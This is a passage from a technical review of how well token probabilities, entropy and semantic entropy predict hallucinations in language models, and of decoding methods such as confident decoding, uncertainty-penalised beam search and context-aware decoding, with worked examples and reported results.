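Abstention has limits of its own. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid hallucination trivially by abstaining on every input, so the real trade-off is with how many questions it still answers. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that limited memory makes this trade-off unavoidable for random facts. They assume that facts are very sparse among plausible statements and that everything outside the training facts counts as false. A memory that accepts every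 fact and wrongly accepts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the falsehoods then needs at least

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for an $\varepsilon$ of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%, and the cost grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Even 1% is a lot when falsehoods are so numerous: of 364 wrong dates for a birthday, between three and four would pass alongside the right one.

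Guo and Li show that when training penalises errors by their log-probability, as it usually does, a model with limited memory does best by giving some falsehoods no confidence and the rest exactly as much confidence as the facts. They observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on the identification numbers of real books. A confidence cutoff cannot separate a fact from a falsehood with the same score, and a stricter cutoff only replaces errors with refusals. Looking the fact up in an external source avoids the problem, because the fact then takes up none of the model's memory.

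## Whether fabricated words have low probability

A cutoff can prevent a fabrication only if the fabricated words have low probability when the model writes them. Researchers have measured how often they do, mostly to detect hallucinations. They compute an uncertainty score for each word, sentence or answer and check whether the false ones score higher.

Some scores use the probability of the token the model wrote, while others use entropy, which describes the whole distribution at that step. The difference matters for a cutoff such as min-p. At a setting of 0.1, min-p removes a wrong token with a probability of 0.05 if the top token has 0.9, but keeps it if the top token has 0.06. Entropy is higher in the second case, so high entropy marks a risky step without showing which candidate is wrong.

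### Early measurements

According to *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023), Xiao and Wang were the first to explore the link between hallucination and predictive uncertainty, in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021). They had four models caption photographs, then checked by hand whether the verb suited the picture in 400 captions per model. The table gives the percentage of unsuitable verbs at each level of entropy.

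| Model | 0.8 or less | 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.4 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 4.0 | Above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 31.0 |
| Att2In | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 12.1 | 22.0 |
| BUTD | 0.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 25.5 |
| Transformer | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 12.0 | 43.8 |

The trend is clear, but the 400 verbs were spread over six levels, so the highest figures are probably based on few cases. Even above 4.0, more than half of the verbs were right.

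Xiao and Wang also separated two sources of uncertainty by training several copies of a network. Suppose that each of three copies gives three tokens a probability of one third. The copies agree that all three tokens are acceptable, and the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data. If instead each copy gives 0.98 to a different token, the average is again one third each, but now the uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from what the networks failed to learn. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the copies:

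$$u_{\text{epistemic}} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The total uncertainty is 1.10 in both cases, but the epistemic part is zero when the copies agree and 0.99 when they disagree. Epistemic uncertainty correlated with hallucination at 0.27 to 0.36, depending on the model, and aleatoric uncertainty at 0.13 to 0.30. Both correlations are weak, and a cutoff can't use epistemic uncertainty, the better predictor, because it is applied to the probabilities from a single network. Even when the copies disagree, each one gives a single word a probability of 98%.

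The result was stronger for whole sentences. Xiao and Wang trained a model to describe tables from Wikipedia and ranked its sentences by average uncertainty. Of the least uncertain 5%, 99.0% were faithful to the table, compared with 78.9% of the middle 5% and 41.3% of the most uncertain 5%. The least uncertain sentences were also less informative. Only 7.7% covered more of the table than the human reference did, compared with 16.9% of the middle 5%.

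Two years later, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on a general-purpose model in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. They asked GPT-3.5 for articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each against web searches. They then picked out the key concepts in each sentence, such as names, places and dates, and scored each concept by its least probable token. They preferred the minimum to an average because an average can hide an improbable token. If a model naming the US president gives "Joe" a probability of 0.1, and "Biden" a probability of 0.95 once "Joe" is written, the average is 0.53.

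Hallucinations became less frequent as this score rose, and the probabilities of true and false concepts differed by about 0.15 on average. But the score was a weak detector. Varshney and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged sentences are really false (precision) as the detector catches more of the false ones (recall). Using the lowest score among a sentence's concepts gave an area of 0.623, compared with about 0.475 for flagging sentences at random, since 47.5% of the sentences contained a hallucination.

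The recall of about 88% in the paper's abstract comes from a different step, in which the system looked up every concept on the web regardless of its probability. When GPT-3.5 answered the same checking questions without searching the web, recall on concepts fell to 46%. The full system, which combined probabilities, web search and rewriting, cut the share of false sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%, probably mostly because of the search.

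Varshney and colleagues also found that a sentence was more often false if an earlier sentence in the same article was false. They conclude that one hallucination causes others, and the argument for cutting off the tail early relies on the same idea. But the pattern could also arise because the model knew less about some topics than others.

### The first fabricated token

Later work examined more closely where in a false passage the uncertainty appears. *HALT* (2026), for example, treats the log-probabilities of a response as a time series instead of reducing them to one number. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) provides the most useful result for judging a cutoff.

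Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked each unsupported passage. The tasks were question answering, summarisation and writing text from data, so most of the errors are departures from a supplied source. The responses came from three Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The responses contained 6,857 unsupported passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens. For every token, Snel and Oh recomputed the logits and derived several scores, including entropy, perplexity and the token's own probability. They compared the first tokens of all unsupported passages with ordinary tokens, then did the same with the second tokens, and so on.

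They measured the difference with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two kinds of token perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

For the first token of an unsupported passage, entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Uncertainty is often high where a fabrication starts, but the fabricated words that follow are about as predictable as any others.

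A cutoff can therefore prevent an error only at the first wrong token. Suppose a source places a meeting in Leeds and the model writes "Bradford". "West Yorkshire" is then a likely continuation, so no cutoff will remove it. A cutoff may even make the error harder to undo, because a sentence that breaks off to correct itself is improbable.

An AUROC of 0.8 can also mean many false alarms for each fabrication caught, because fabricated passages begin at only a small share of tokens. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and 100 tokens in 10,000 begin a fabrication, a threshold that flags 5% of the ordinary tokens catches about 32 of the 100 and also flags 495 harmless tokens. Snel and Oh add that the signal varied greatly between responses, so no single threshold would suit them all. They did not separate statements that contradict the source from statements that only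 add to it, and their results depend on the annotators having marked the right starting point.

Of all the scores tested, entropy gave the clearest signal of fabrication. This is a problem for min-p, top-p and eta-sampling, because they admit more tokens when the distribution is flat, and fabrications tend to begin at such steps. If a model assigns ten towns a probability of 0.1 each, for example, min-p keeps all ten.

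### Errors that a model makes with certainty

Many false answers have high probability even at the first token. The model may have learned a common misconception, but high-probability errors also occur on questions that the same model can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more prompts.

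Both studies had to establish that the model knew the answer. *HACK* had each model answer questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, six times each, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. It counted a fact as known only if all six answers matched the reference. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B passed this test on about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of those from Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of the questions got both right and wrong answers.

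The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one prompt imitated a child with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* added neutral prompts and prompts that demanded accuracy. The models now answered between 3.7% and 14% of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, the prompt and the collection. Llama, for instance, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulous.

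A model might give six right answers in one format through a fragile association rather than knowledge, so *HACK* used steering to check its classification of facts as known or unknown. Steering adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, pointing from their average for wrong answers towards their average for right ones. It supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

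The researchers measured certainty in three ways: by the probability of the first token in the answer, by the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and by a score based on the meaning of several sampled answers. To turn each measure into a yes-or-no label, they chose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes if one assumes that right answers are certain and wrong ones are not:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\} \Big)$$

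The researchers chose the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers are naturally far more common, and in those proportions the best threshold would be lower and would label more of the wrong answers as certain. Using equal numbers therefore biases the test against their hypothesis.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 10% to 40% of the hallucinations on known facts were above the threshold. In *HACK*, the share was 9% to 43% and varied considerably with the questions. By first-token probability, 17.6% of Mistral's hallucinations were certain on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions. Under neutral prompts, Mistral answered only about 9% of its known Natural Questions incorrectly, so certain errors affected roughly 3% to 4% of the answers it knew.

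The errors made with high certainty also recurred on the same questions under different prompts more often than chance would predict. *HACK* measured the overlap between the sets of these errors from different prompts by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the overlap averaged 41%, compared with 14% for random samples of its hallucinations.

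*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-following version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. When a wrong token has that much probability, min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 0.09 or higher. The right answer can have at most the remaining 0.1, so the cutoff almost certainly removes it and keeps the wrong one. Gemma-2-27B made its errors with no less certainty than the 9-billion-parameter version, but neither study tested a larger model.

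The 9% to 43% range understates, in one respect, how hard it is to prevent hallucinations with a cutoff. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* counts only hallucinations that appear under greedy decoding, where the model picks the most probable token at every step. Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep that token, so they could not have removed any of these errors, including the majority that the researchers classed as uncertain.

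### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about meaning

Many harmless words also have low probability. A biography can open with the person's name, year of birth or profession, and each opening may have a low probability because the others are equally good. Xiao and Wang noted that entropy has two sources, the choice among suitable tokens and the probability assigned to unsuitable ones, and only the second is related to hallucination. Varshney and colleagues had the same problem when they took the minimum probability over all tokens in a sentence instead of only those in its key concepts. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.623 to 0.568.

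Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of words. The method has the model answer a question ten times. A second model, GPT-3.5, then groups the answers, placing two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

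$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\ln P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability that an answer belongs to group $c$. The simplest version uses the share of the ten answers in each group.

Suppose we ask two models for the capital of Australia ten times each. The first answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. The entropy of its wordings is 1.09, but its semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers mean the same thing. The second answers "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times, which gives 0.69 by either measure. The model that always gives the right answer therefore looks less certain if we measure entropy by wording.

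Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic problems. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the token sequences. Token probabilities evidently depend a good deal on phrasing.

They restrict their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. Semantic entropy does not detect errors that the model makes consistently, so it would miss most of the confident errors in the previous section's misconception example. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case it treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, and it labelled a correct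 response as a confabulation.

The experiment also provides some evidence about cutoffs, although Farquhar and colleagues did not design it to test them. They sampled the ten answers with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, and the answers still disagreed in meaning often enough to predict errors. The answer they judged for correctness was sampled at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Many confabulations evidently still occur with cutoffs and at low temperature.

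A decoder can't easily use semantic entropy in place of token probability, because calculating it requires the model to write several complete answers, which are then grouped by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used it to decide which questions the model should decline. A decoder has to apply a cutoff to each token as the model generates it, and the cutoff treats an unusual but accurate adjective exactly like a wrong date of the same rank and probability.

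### Results on newer models

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two kinds of signal on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. It used seven sets of tasks, ranging from ambiguous trivia to financial summaries and handwritten cheques, and normally drew ten responses per question at temperature 1.

When a model hallucinated on a question, its responses often all fell into a single group, which gives a semantic entropy of zero, the same as for a reliably correct answer. The share of hallucinated questions where this happened ranged from 39% for the ambiguous trivia to 99% for the financial summaries.

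Coarse grouping may explain part of this. Pawar and colleagues grouped responses by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A summary with one wrong figure has nearly the same embedding as the correct summary. On the financial summaries from GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than chance. A related measure that uses the degree of similarity, without sorting responses into groups, reached 0.750, so the responses did differ in ways that the grouping had discarded.

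Token probabilities helped detect some of the missed cases. Pawar and colleagues combined the average token entropy and the variation in confidence between responses into a single score. When all responses fell into one group, this score was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven task sets. Depending on the task set, 21% to 56% of those hallucinations still scored lower than the median question without a hallucination. The figure would be about 50% if the score were uninformative.

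The most useful signal of hallucination depended on the task. Token confidence worked best on finance and law questions that required exact names, dates and amounts. In one example, the expected answer was 15 December 2022, and the hallucinated response changed only the year. Disagreement among answers was misleading on ambiguous trivia, because a question about the size of a criminal jury, for example, has several right answers. On a reading-comprehension set, response length was the strongest signal.

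A classifier trained on both kinds of signal had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and task set, and was within 0.05 of the best in 20. It needed labelled examples from the same task. On every task set, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method, so the exact ranking means little. The GPT-5.4 results also lack token entropy, because the model's API returned the probability of only one candidate per token.

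Sampling settings also affected detection. On questions that combine several facts, raising the temperature made the responses more varied, and the combined classifier's AUROC rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On the ambiguous trivia, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461. More confident decoding can therefore make errors harder to detect on some tasks, because it reduces disagreement between responses.

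### From detecting errors to preventing them

Detection studies compare different steps or different answers, whereas a cutoff chooses among the candidates at a single step. Low probability can therefore correlate strongly with error even where a cutoff is almost useless. Suppose a model faces 50 questions like the well-known fact in the previous section and 50 like the unknown birthday. Plain sampling gives about 45 right answers and 55 wrong ones. Nearly all the right answers have a probability of 0.90 and all the wrong ones are improbable, so probability detects errors with an AUROC close to 1.

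Top-p sampling at 0.9 would prevent only the five errors on well-known facts and leave the 50 wrong birthdays. A rule that withheld every answer with a probability below 0.5 would prevent all 55 errors. The early studies of low-confidence text are therefore better evidence for checking or withholding such text than for removing improbable tokens.

Even if low probability is only weakly correlated with fabrication, a cutoff could in principle remove many errors from the tail, though most of the tokens it discards would be harmless. These false alarms have different effects in detection and prevention. A detector that flags 15 harmless tokens for every fabricated one wastes a great deal of a reader's time. When a cutoff removes a harmless token, the model writes a more common word instead, which makes the text less varied but usually leaves it true.

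Whether removing improbable words reduces errors depends on which token replaces the wrong one. An AUROC doesn't measure this, because it uses only the scores of the text the model wrote, not whether the right token ranked above or below the wrong one. To find out, researchers have to change the decoding rule, keep the model and questions the same, and count the errors again.

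## Confidence scores for text written from a source

Decoding rules are easier to test when a model writes from a supplied source, because a reader can check every statement against it. A source also allows a better definition of confidence. A word can be probable because it appears in the source or because it is common in sentences of that kind, and the raw token probability doesn't distinguish the two. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) presents a score that distinguishes them and calls the method confident decoding.

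The task was to write the opening sentence of a biography from a Wikipedia infobox, the table of facts beside an article. The networks were small and were trained only for this task. The data came from WikiBio, a collection that pairs 728,321 infoboxes with the first sentences of their articles.

### Why the references teach a model to invent

The infobox for Frank Lino gives his date and place of birth and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". The reference sentence the model is trained to write describes him as a caporegime in the Bonanno crime family who later became an informant, which nothing in the infobox supports. Ordinary training still penalises the model for giving those words a low probability, so the best it can do is learn which occupations tend to follow "is an American" and guess. A standard model wrote that Lino was a "criminal defense attorney", perhaps because the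 caption mentions the FBI.

Such references are common. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found that 62% of the references in a WikiBio sample contained information that raters could not infer from the table, although the raters' agreement was only fair. Tian and colleagues argue that cleaner references would not solve the whole problem, because models trained on them also hallucinate. They suspect that a model often produces a content word without using the source, only because the phrase is fluent.

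Unsupported references also distort the scores that researchers use to compare systems. BLEU, a common measure, counts the word sequences that an output shares with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The reference text names his band, but his infobox does not. A sentence that falsely places him in the Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79, while a true sentence saying that he came from Seattle gets 0.73.

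Their alternative, PARENT, compares the output with both the reference and the table. For word sequences $g$ of length $n$, its precision is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_g \#(g)\,\big[r(g) + (1-r(g))\,w(g)\big]}{\sum_g \#(g)},$$

where $\#(g)$ is how often the output contains $g$, $r(g)$ is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches, and $w(g)$ is, in the simplest version, the share of the words in $g$ that appear in the table. Recall measures how much of the table and of the supported part of the reference the output covers. PARENT gives the false sentence about Dahlquist 0.76 and the true one 0.84.

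Across different systems, PARENT had an average correlation of 0.84 with human preferences, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. It is much less reliable for single sentences. Even the best version matched the human rater's choice between two sentences only about 60% of the time.

### Separating the source from fluent habit

At each step, the network of Tian and colleagues uses the sum $v_t = a_t + h_t$ to choose the next word. The vector $a_t$ holds information just taken from the table through attention, which weights the parts of the table by relevance. The vector $h_t$ represents the words written so far. To keep the two vectors' information separate, the researchers let the attention weights sum to less than one, so that the network can give the table little or no weight, and they kept information from earlier readings of the table out of $h_t$.

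The attention score then measures how much the table contributes:

$$A_t = \frac{\lVert a_t\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert a_t\rVert+\lVert h_t\rVert+\lVert v_t\rVert\big)}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. The score always lies between 0 and 1. If both vectors point the same way, the score is the table's share of their combined length, so lengths of 3 for $a_t$ and 1 for $h_t$ give a score of 0.75. Words that the table supported usually scored 0.6 to 0.9.

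A low attention score doesn't prove that a word is invented, because words such as "born" and "is" need no source. A second, separate language model recognises these. An ordinary language model would be unsuitable, since it could memorise facts. If the only Walter in the training data is a pilot, it would learn that "pilot" follows "Walter is a". The researchers therefore partly replace each earlier word with a blank before this second model reads it, and the higher the word's attention score, the more of it they replace. The model learns sentence templates and gives each word a probability $P_B$. The confidence score combines the two:

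$$C_t = A_t + (1-A_t)\,P_B$$

The following values are invented, but the attention scores are in the ranges that Tian and colleagues observed.

| Word in the sentence about Lino | Attention score | Template probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| "Brooklyn" | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| "criminal" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

This confidence is different from the probability that top-p and min-p use. "Criminal" may well be the network's most probable next word, in which case every common cutoff keeps it. Its confidence is still low, because it comes from neither the table nor the template. A rare surname copied from the table may have a low raw probability but a high confidence.

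The score probably works best on the first word of an invented phrase. Once the network has generated "criminal defense" without drawing on the table, the template model receives those words almost in full and may assign "attorney" a high probability.

### Training on the supported words

The confidence score has parameters of its own, which the network must learn without anyone marking the unsupported words. Tian and colleagues assume that each reference $y$ contains a hidden sub-sequence $z$ of trustworthy words. During training, the method keeps each token at random, with probability

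$$Q(\text{keep}) = \frac{C_t^{\,\rho}}{C_t^{\,\rho}+\gamma}.$$

Since $\rho$ starts at 0 and $\gamma$ at 1, every token initially has a 50% chance of being kept. Training adjusts both numbers, and on WikiBio $\rho$ rose to about 3.4. At that value, the odds of keeping a token with confidence 0.9 are about 42 times the odds for one with confidence 0.3.

The aim is still to make the reference probable given the table $x$. By Bayes' rule,

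$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(y\mid z,x)\,P(z\mid x)}{P(z\mid y,x)}.$$

The researchers set the first factor to 1, because the network never has to restore the dropped words when it is used. The denominator can't be modelled freely, so they approximate it with $Q$, a technique called variational Bayes. This gives an upper limit on the loss, which training then reduces:

$$-\log P(y\mid x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[-\log P(z\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log Q(z\mid y,x)\big]$$

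The first term trains the network to write only the words that were kept. On its own, it would reward dropping nearly every word, since a very short text is easy to predict. The second term counters this because it is lowest when keeping and dropping are equally likely. Dropping a word helps most when the network cannot predict it from the table, as with "caporegime".

### What happens to a low-confidence word

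When the trained network writes, it multiplies each token's probability by a power of its confidence and rescales:

$$\hat P(y_t) \propto P(y_t)\; C_t^{\,\kappa}$$

The method also learns $\kappa$, which was about 0.65 on WikiBio. Suppose an unsupported word has probability 0.5 and confidence 0.3, while a supported one has probability 0.3 and confidence 0.9. Multiplying each probability by the confidence raised to the power $\kappa$ gives 0.23 for the unsupported word and 0.28 for the supported one, so the supported word ranks first. A cutoff never moves a less probable word above a more probable one.

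In some versions, a second mechanism replaces any token below a confidence threshold with a blank. The network continues from the blank, cannot write two blanks in a row, and deletes all blanks at the end. Tian and colleagues compare this to pausing to rethink.

For Frank Lino, one version of the method generated a sentence that ended at "is an American". Another, with a threshold of 0.5, described him as an American actor. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removed the claim that he was an actor, but the sentence broke off at "is a former American".

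### Results on WikiBio

Tian and colleagues applied the method to a pointer-generator, which can copy words directly from the table, and a BERT-to-LSTM model, which processes the table with a pretrained network. Human raters judged 500 outputs from each system. They counted a sentence as faithful if the table or the reference supported everything in it, so a guess that was missing from the table but matched the reference was not an error. Coverage is the share of the table that the sentence used.

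| System | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Average length | Faithful | Coverage | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 77.6 | 42.1 | 19.1 | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% |
| The same, confident | 79.5 | 40.6 | 17.0 | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% |
| BERT-to-LSTM | 77.1 | 40.6 | 20.1 | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% |
| Confident, threshold 0.5 | 80.2 | 42.5 | 19.3 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% |
| Confident, threshold 0.8 | 80.4 | 41.5 | 18.7 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% |
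| Confident, threshold 0.8, longer output favoured | 78.8 | 44.1 | 21.4 | 80.8% | 40.2% | 85.4% |

For the pointer-generator, the share of unfaithful sentences fell by about a third, from 20.4% to 13.2%, the only gain in faithfulness that the paper marks as statistically significant. The sentences also became 11% shorter, which left fewer opportunities for error, and covered slightly less of the table. But brevity can't explain all the gains, because with a threshold of 0.5 the second network improved in both precision and recall while its sentences shrank by less than a word.

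The strict threshold made the text less fluent, and the method sometimes omitted facts it could have used. The infobox of the politician Robert Marshall lists his district as the 3rd. The ordinary pointer-generator wrote 41, and the confident version left the district out. Some invented details also remained. When the table didn't name the club of the footballer Rohan Robertson, the second network produced Carlton at every setting, but he had played for North Melbourne.

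Removing parts of the method one at a time helps to show where the gain came from. The pointer-generator's precision was 77.6 for the ordinary network and 79.5 with the full method. When the researchers used the raw token probability as the confidence, precision was 78.8, about 60% of the improvement, with a smaller loss of recall than the full method. When they trained on whole references and only reranked words during writing, precision was 78.3 and recall rose slightly. Much of the benefit of "confident decoding" evidently came from changing what the network learned.

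### Penalising uncertainty during beam search

Xiao and Wang used their link between uncertainty and hallucination to change beam search. Their version scores each partial sentence $y$ by

$$\log P(y\mid x) - \lambda\, u(y\mid x),$$

where $u$ is its accumulated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The penalty is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it steers the search away from uncertain positions but doesn't help it choose the right word there.

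They tested the method on sentences written from Wikipedia tables, using five copies of the network to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and had people judge 100 outputs at each setting.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Faithful | Fluent | Less coverage than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 41% |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 52% |

With 100 outputs, a difference of five points in faithfulness could easily be chance, while the loss of fluency is much clearer. The penalty removed both true and false details. The ordinary search produced the claim that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award "for his performance in janet gaynor", and a penalty of 10 removed that phrase. In another sentence, a penalty of 20 removed the correct fact that an athlete had competed at the 2008 Olympics.

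For image captions, penalising epistemic uncertainty worked better than penalising aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects variety in the data. A strong epistemic penalty reduced hallucination from 5.5% to 3.6% and the number of objects mentioned by 11%. A strong aleatoric penalty reduced hallucination only to 4.1% but objects by 41%, and it made 28% of the captions generic, including one that said there was no image to describe. *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* points out that the penalty method also can't be combined with top-k sampling.

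### Wider sampling in conversation

A simpler experiment compares ordinary decoding rules when a source is available. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) trained chatbots on conversations in which one person had consulted Wikipedia. They measured Knowledge F1, the word overlap between a reply and the passage the human speaker had used. The table compares a chatbot without retrieval with two that looked up five Wikipedia passages for each reply.

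| Decoding | No retrieval | Retrieval, first design | Retrieval, second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.6 | 26.5 | 27.8 |
| Top-p, $p=0.3$ | 16.0 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 13.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 14.4 | 19.0 | 19.9 |

Wider sampling lowered the overlap in all three systems. Shuster and colleagues infer that it increased hallucination. This inference has some support, because Knowledge F1, the measure of overlap, had a correlation of −0.95 across nine systems with the hallucination rate that human raters reported. But the raters did not compare different decoding rules for the same system. Wider sampling also produces more paraphrases, which lower the overlap even when they are correct.

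Retrieval mattered more than the decoding method. Even with the widest sampling, both retrieval systems scored higher on overlap than the chatbot without retrieval did using beam search. Human raters found hallucinations in 68% of replies without retrieval, compared with 8% for the best retrieval system.

### Boosting what the source makes more likely

Context-aware decoding needs no special training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the source $c$ and once with only the question $x$, and favour the tokens that the source makes more likely:

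$$\tilde P(y_t) \propto P(y_t\mid c,x)\left(\frac{P(y_t\mid c,x)}{P(y_t\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. The researchers used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the source contradicts what the model learned in training. In their example, a document says that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answers "Two". Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 and "Three" 0.4 with the document, and 0.8 and 0.1 without it. In both cases, some other answer gets the remaining 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "Three" rises to about 0.80 and that of "Two" falls to about 0.16.

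The ratio can also promote a token from the tail. If another token had a probability of 0.001 with the document and 0.000001 without it, the adjustment would raise its probability to about a third. A cutoff applied after the adjustment, like the top-p cutoff Shi and colleagues used for summaries, would then keep it.

Context-aware decoding improved every automatic score for summaries in all eight models tested. For LLaMA-30B on news articles, a score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The effect was larger on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose source documents contain a deliberately substituted answer. The same model gave the substituted answer 9.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. A model does well on this test by repeating a false statement from the source, so the test measures faithfulness, not factuality. On the original documents, the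 two FLAN-T5 models, which had already trained on these questions, lost 1.5 and 3 points.

### Successors and current standing

Tian and colleagues' score depends on a network that keeps the source and the written text in separate vectors. Current language models process both together, and recent methods mostly build on context-aware decoding, which needs only the output probabilities. Some vary the strength of the contrast at each step. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) again uses attention, this time to predict whether the source conflicts with the model's memory. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines the support from each document with the model's confidence in each token.

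*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that these methods can do harm when the source is wrong. Suppose a model's memory favours Canberra over Sydney by 4 to 1 as the capital of Australia, but a mistaken document makes the model favour Sydney by 3 to 1. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$ squares the second ratio and multiplies it by the first, so Sydney becomes 36 times as likely as Canberra. The error grows as the model's memory favours the right answer more strongly. When models knew the answer and the source was false, existing methods gave the right answer less than 6% of the time. A method that chooses at each step whether to favour the memory or the source raised this to between 16% and 33%.

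An accurate source can also mislead a model. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) paired questions with passages that mentioned related details, such as a nearby year, but did not contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.4% of these questions correctly without the passage, 36.2% with it, and 11.4% with the passage and context-aware decoding. Their method uses context-aware decoding only when neither the model's memory nor the source gives a clear answer, which was the case for 1% to 2% of tokens. It scored 66.0% in their main comparison but only about 30% in tests of its settings on the same model, so its advantage is uncertain.

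*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these decoders on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 on passages with altered facts, but lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary passages. Tao and Agrawal's method scored almost the same as ordinary sampling on both kinds of passage.

Lee and colleagues do better by checking the finished answer. Their procedure keeps an ordinary answer if it appears in the passage, and otherwise tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding. This raised the two scores to 72.8 and 77.0 and turned only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages wrong. It processed 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The check suits short answers that a passage states directly. A version that replaced contrastive decoding with a stricter instruction to use the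 passage kept roughly half of the overall gain and still beat all eight methods they compared it with.

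## Narrowing the choice of words in open-ended text

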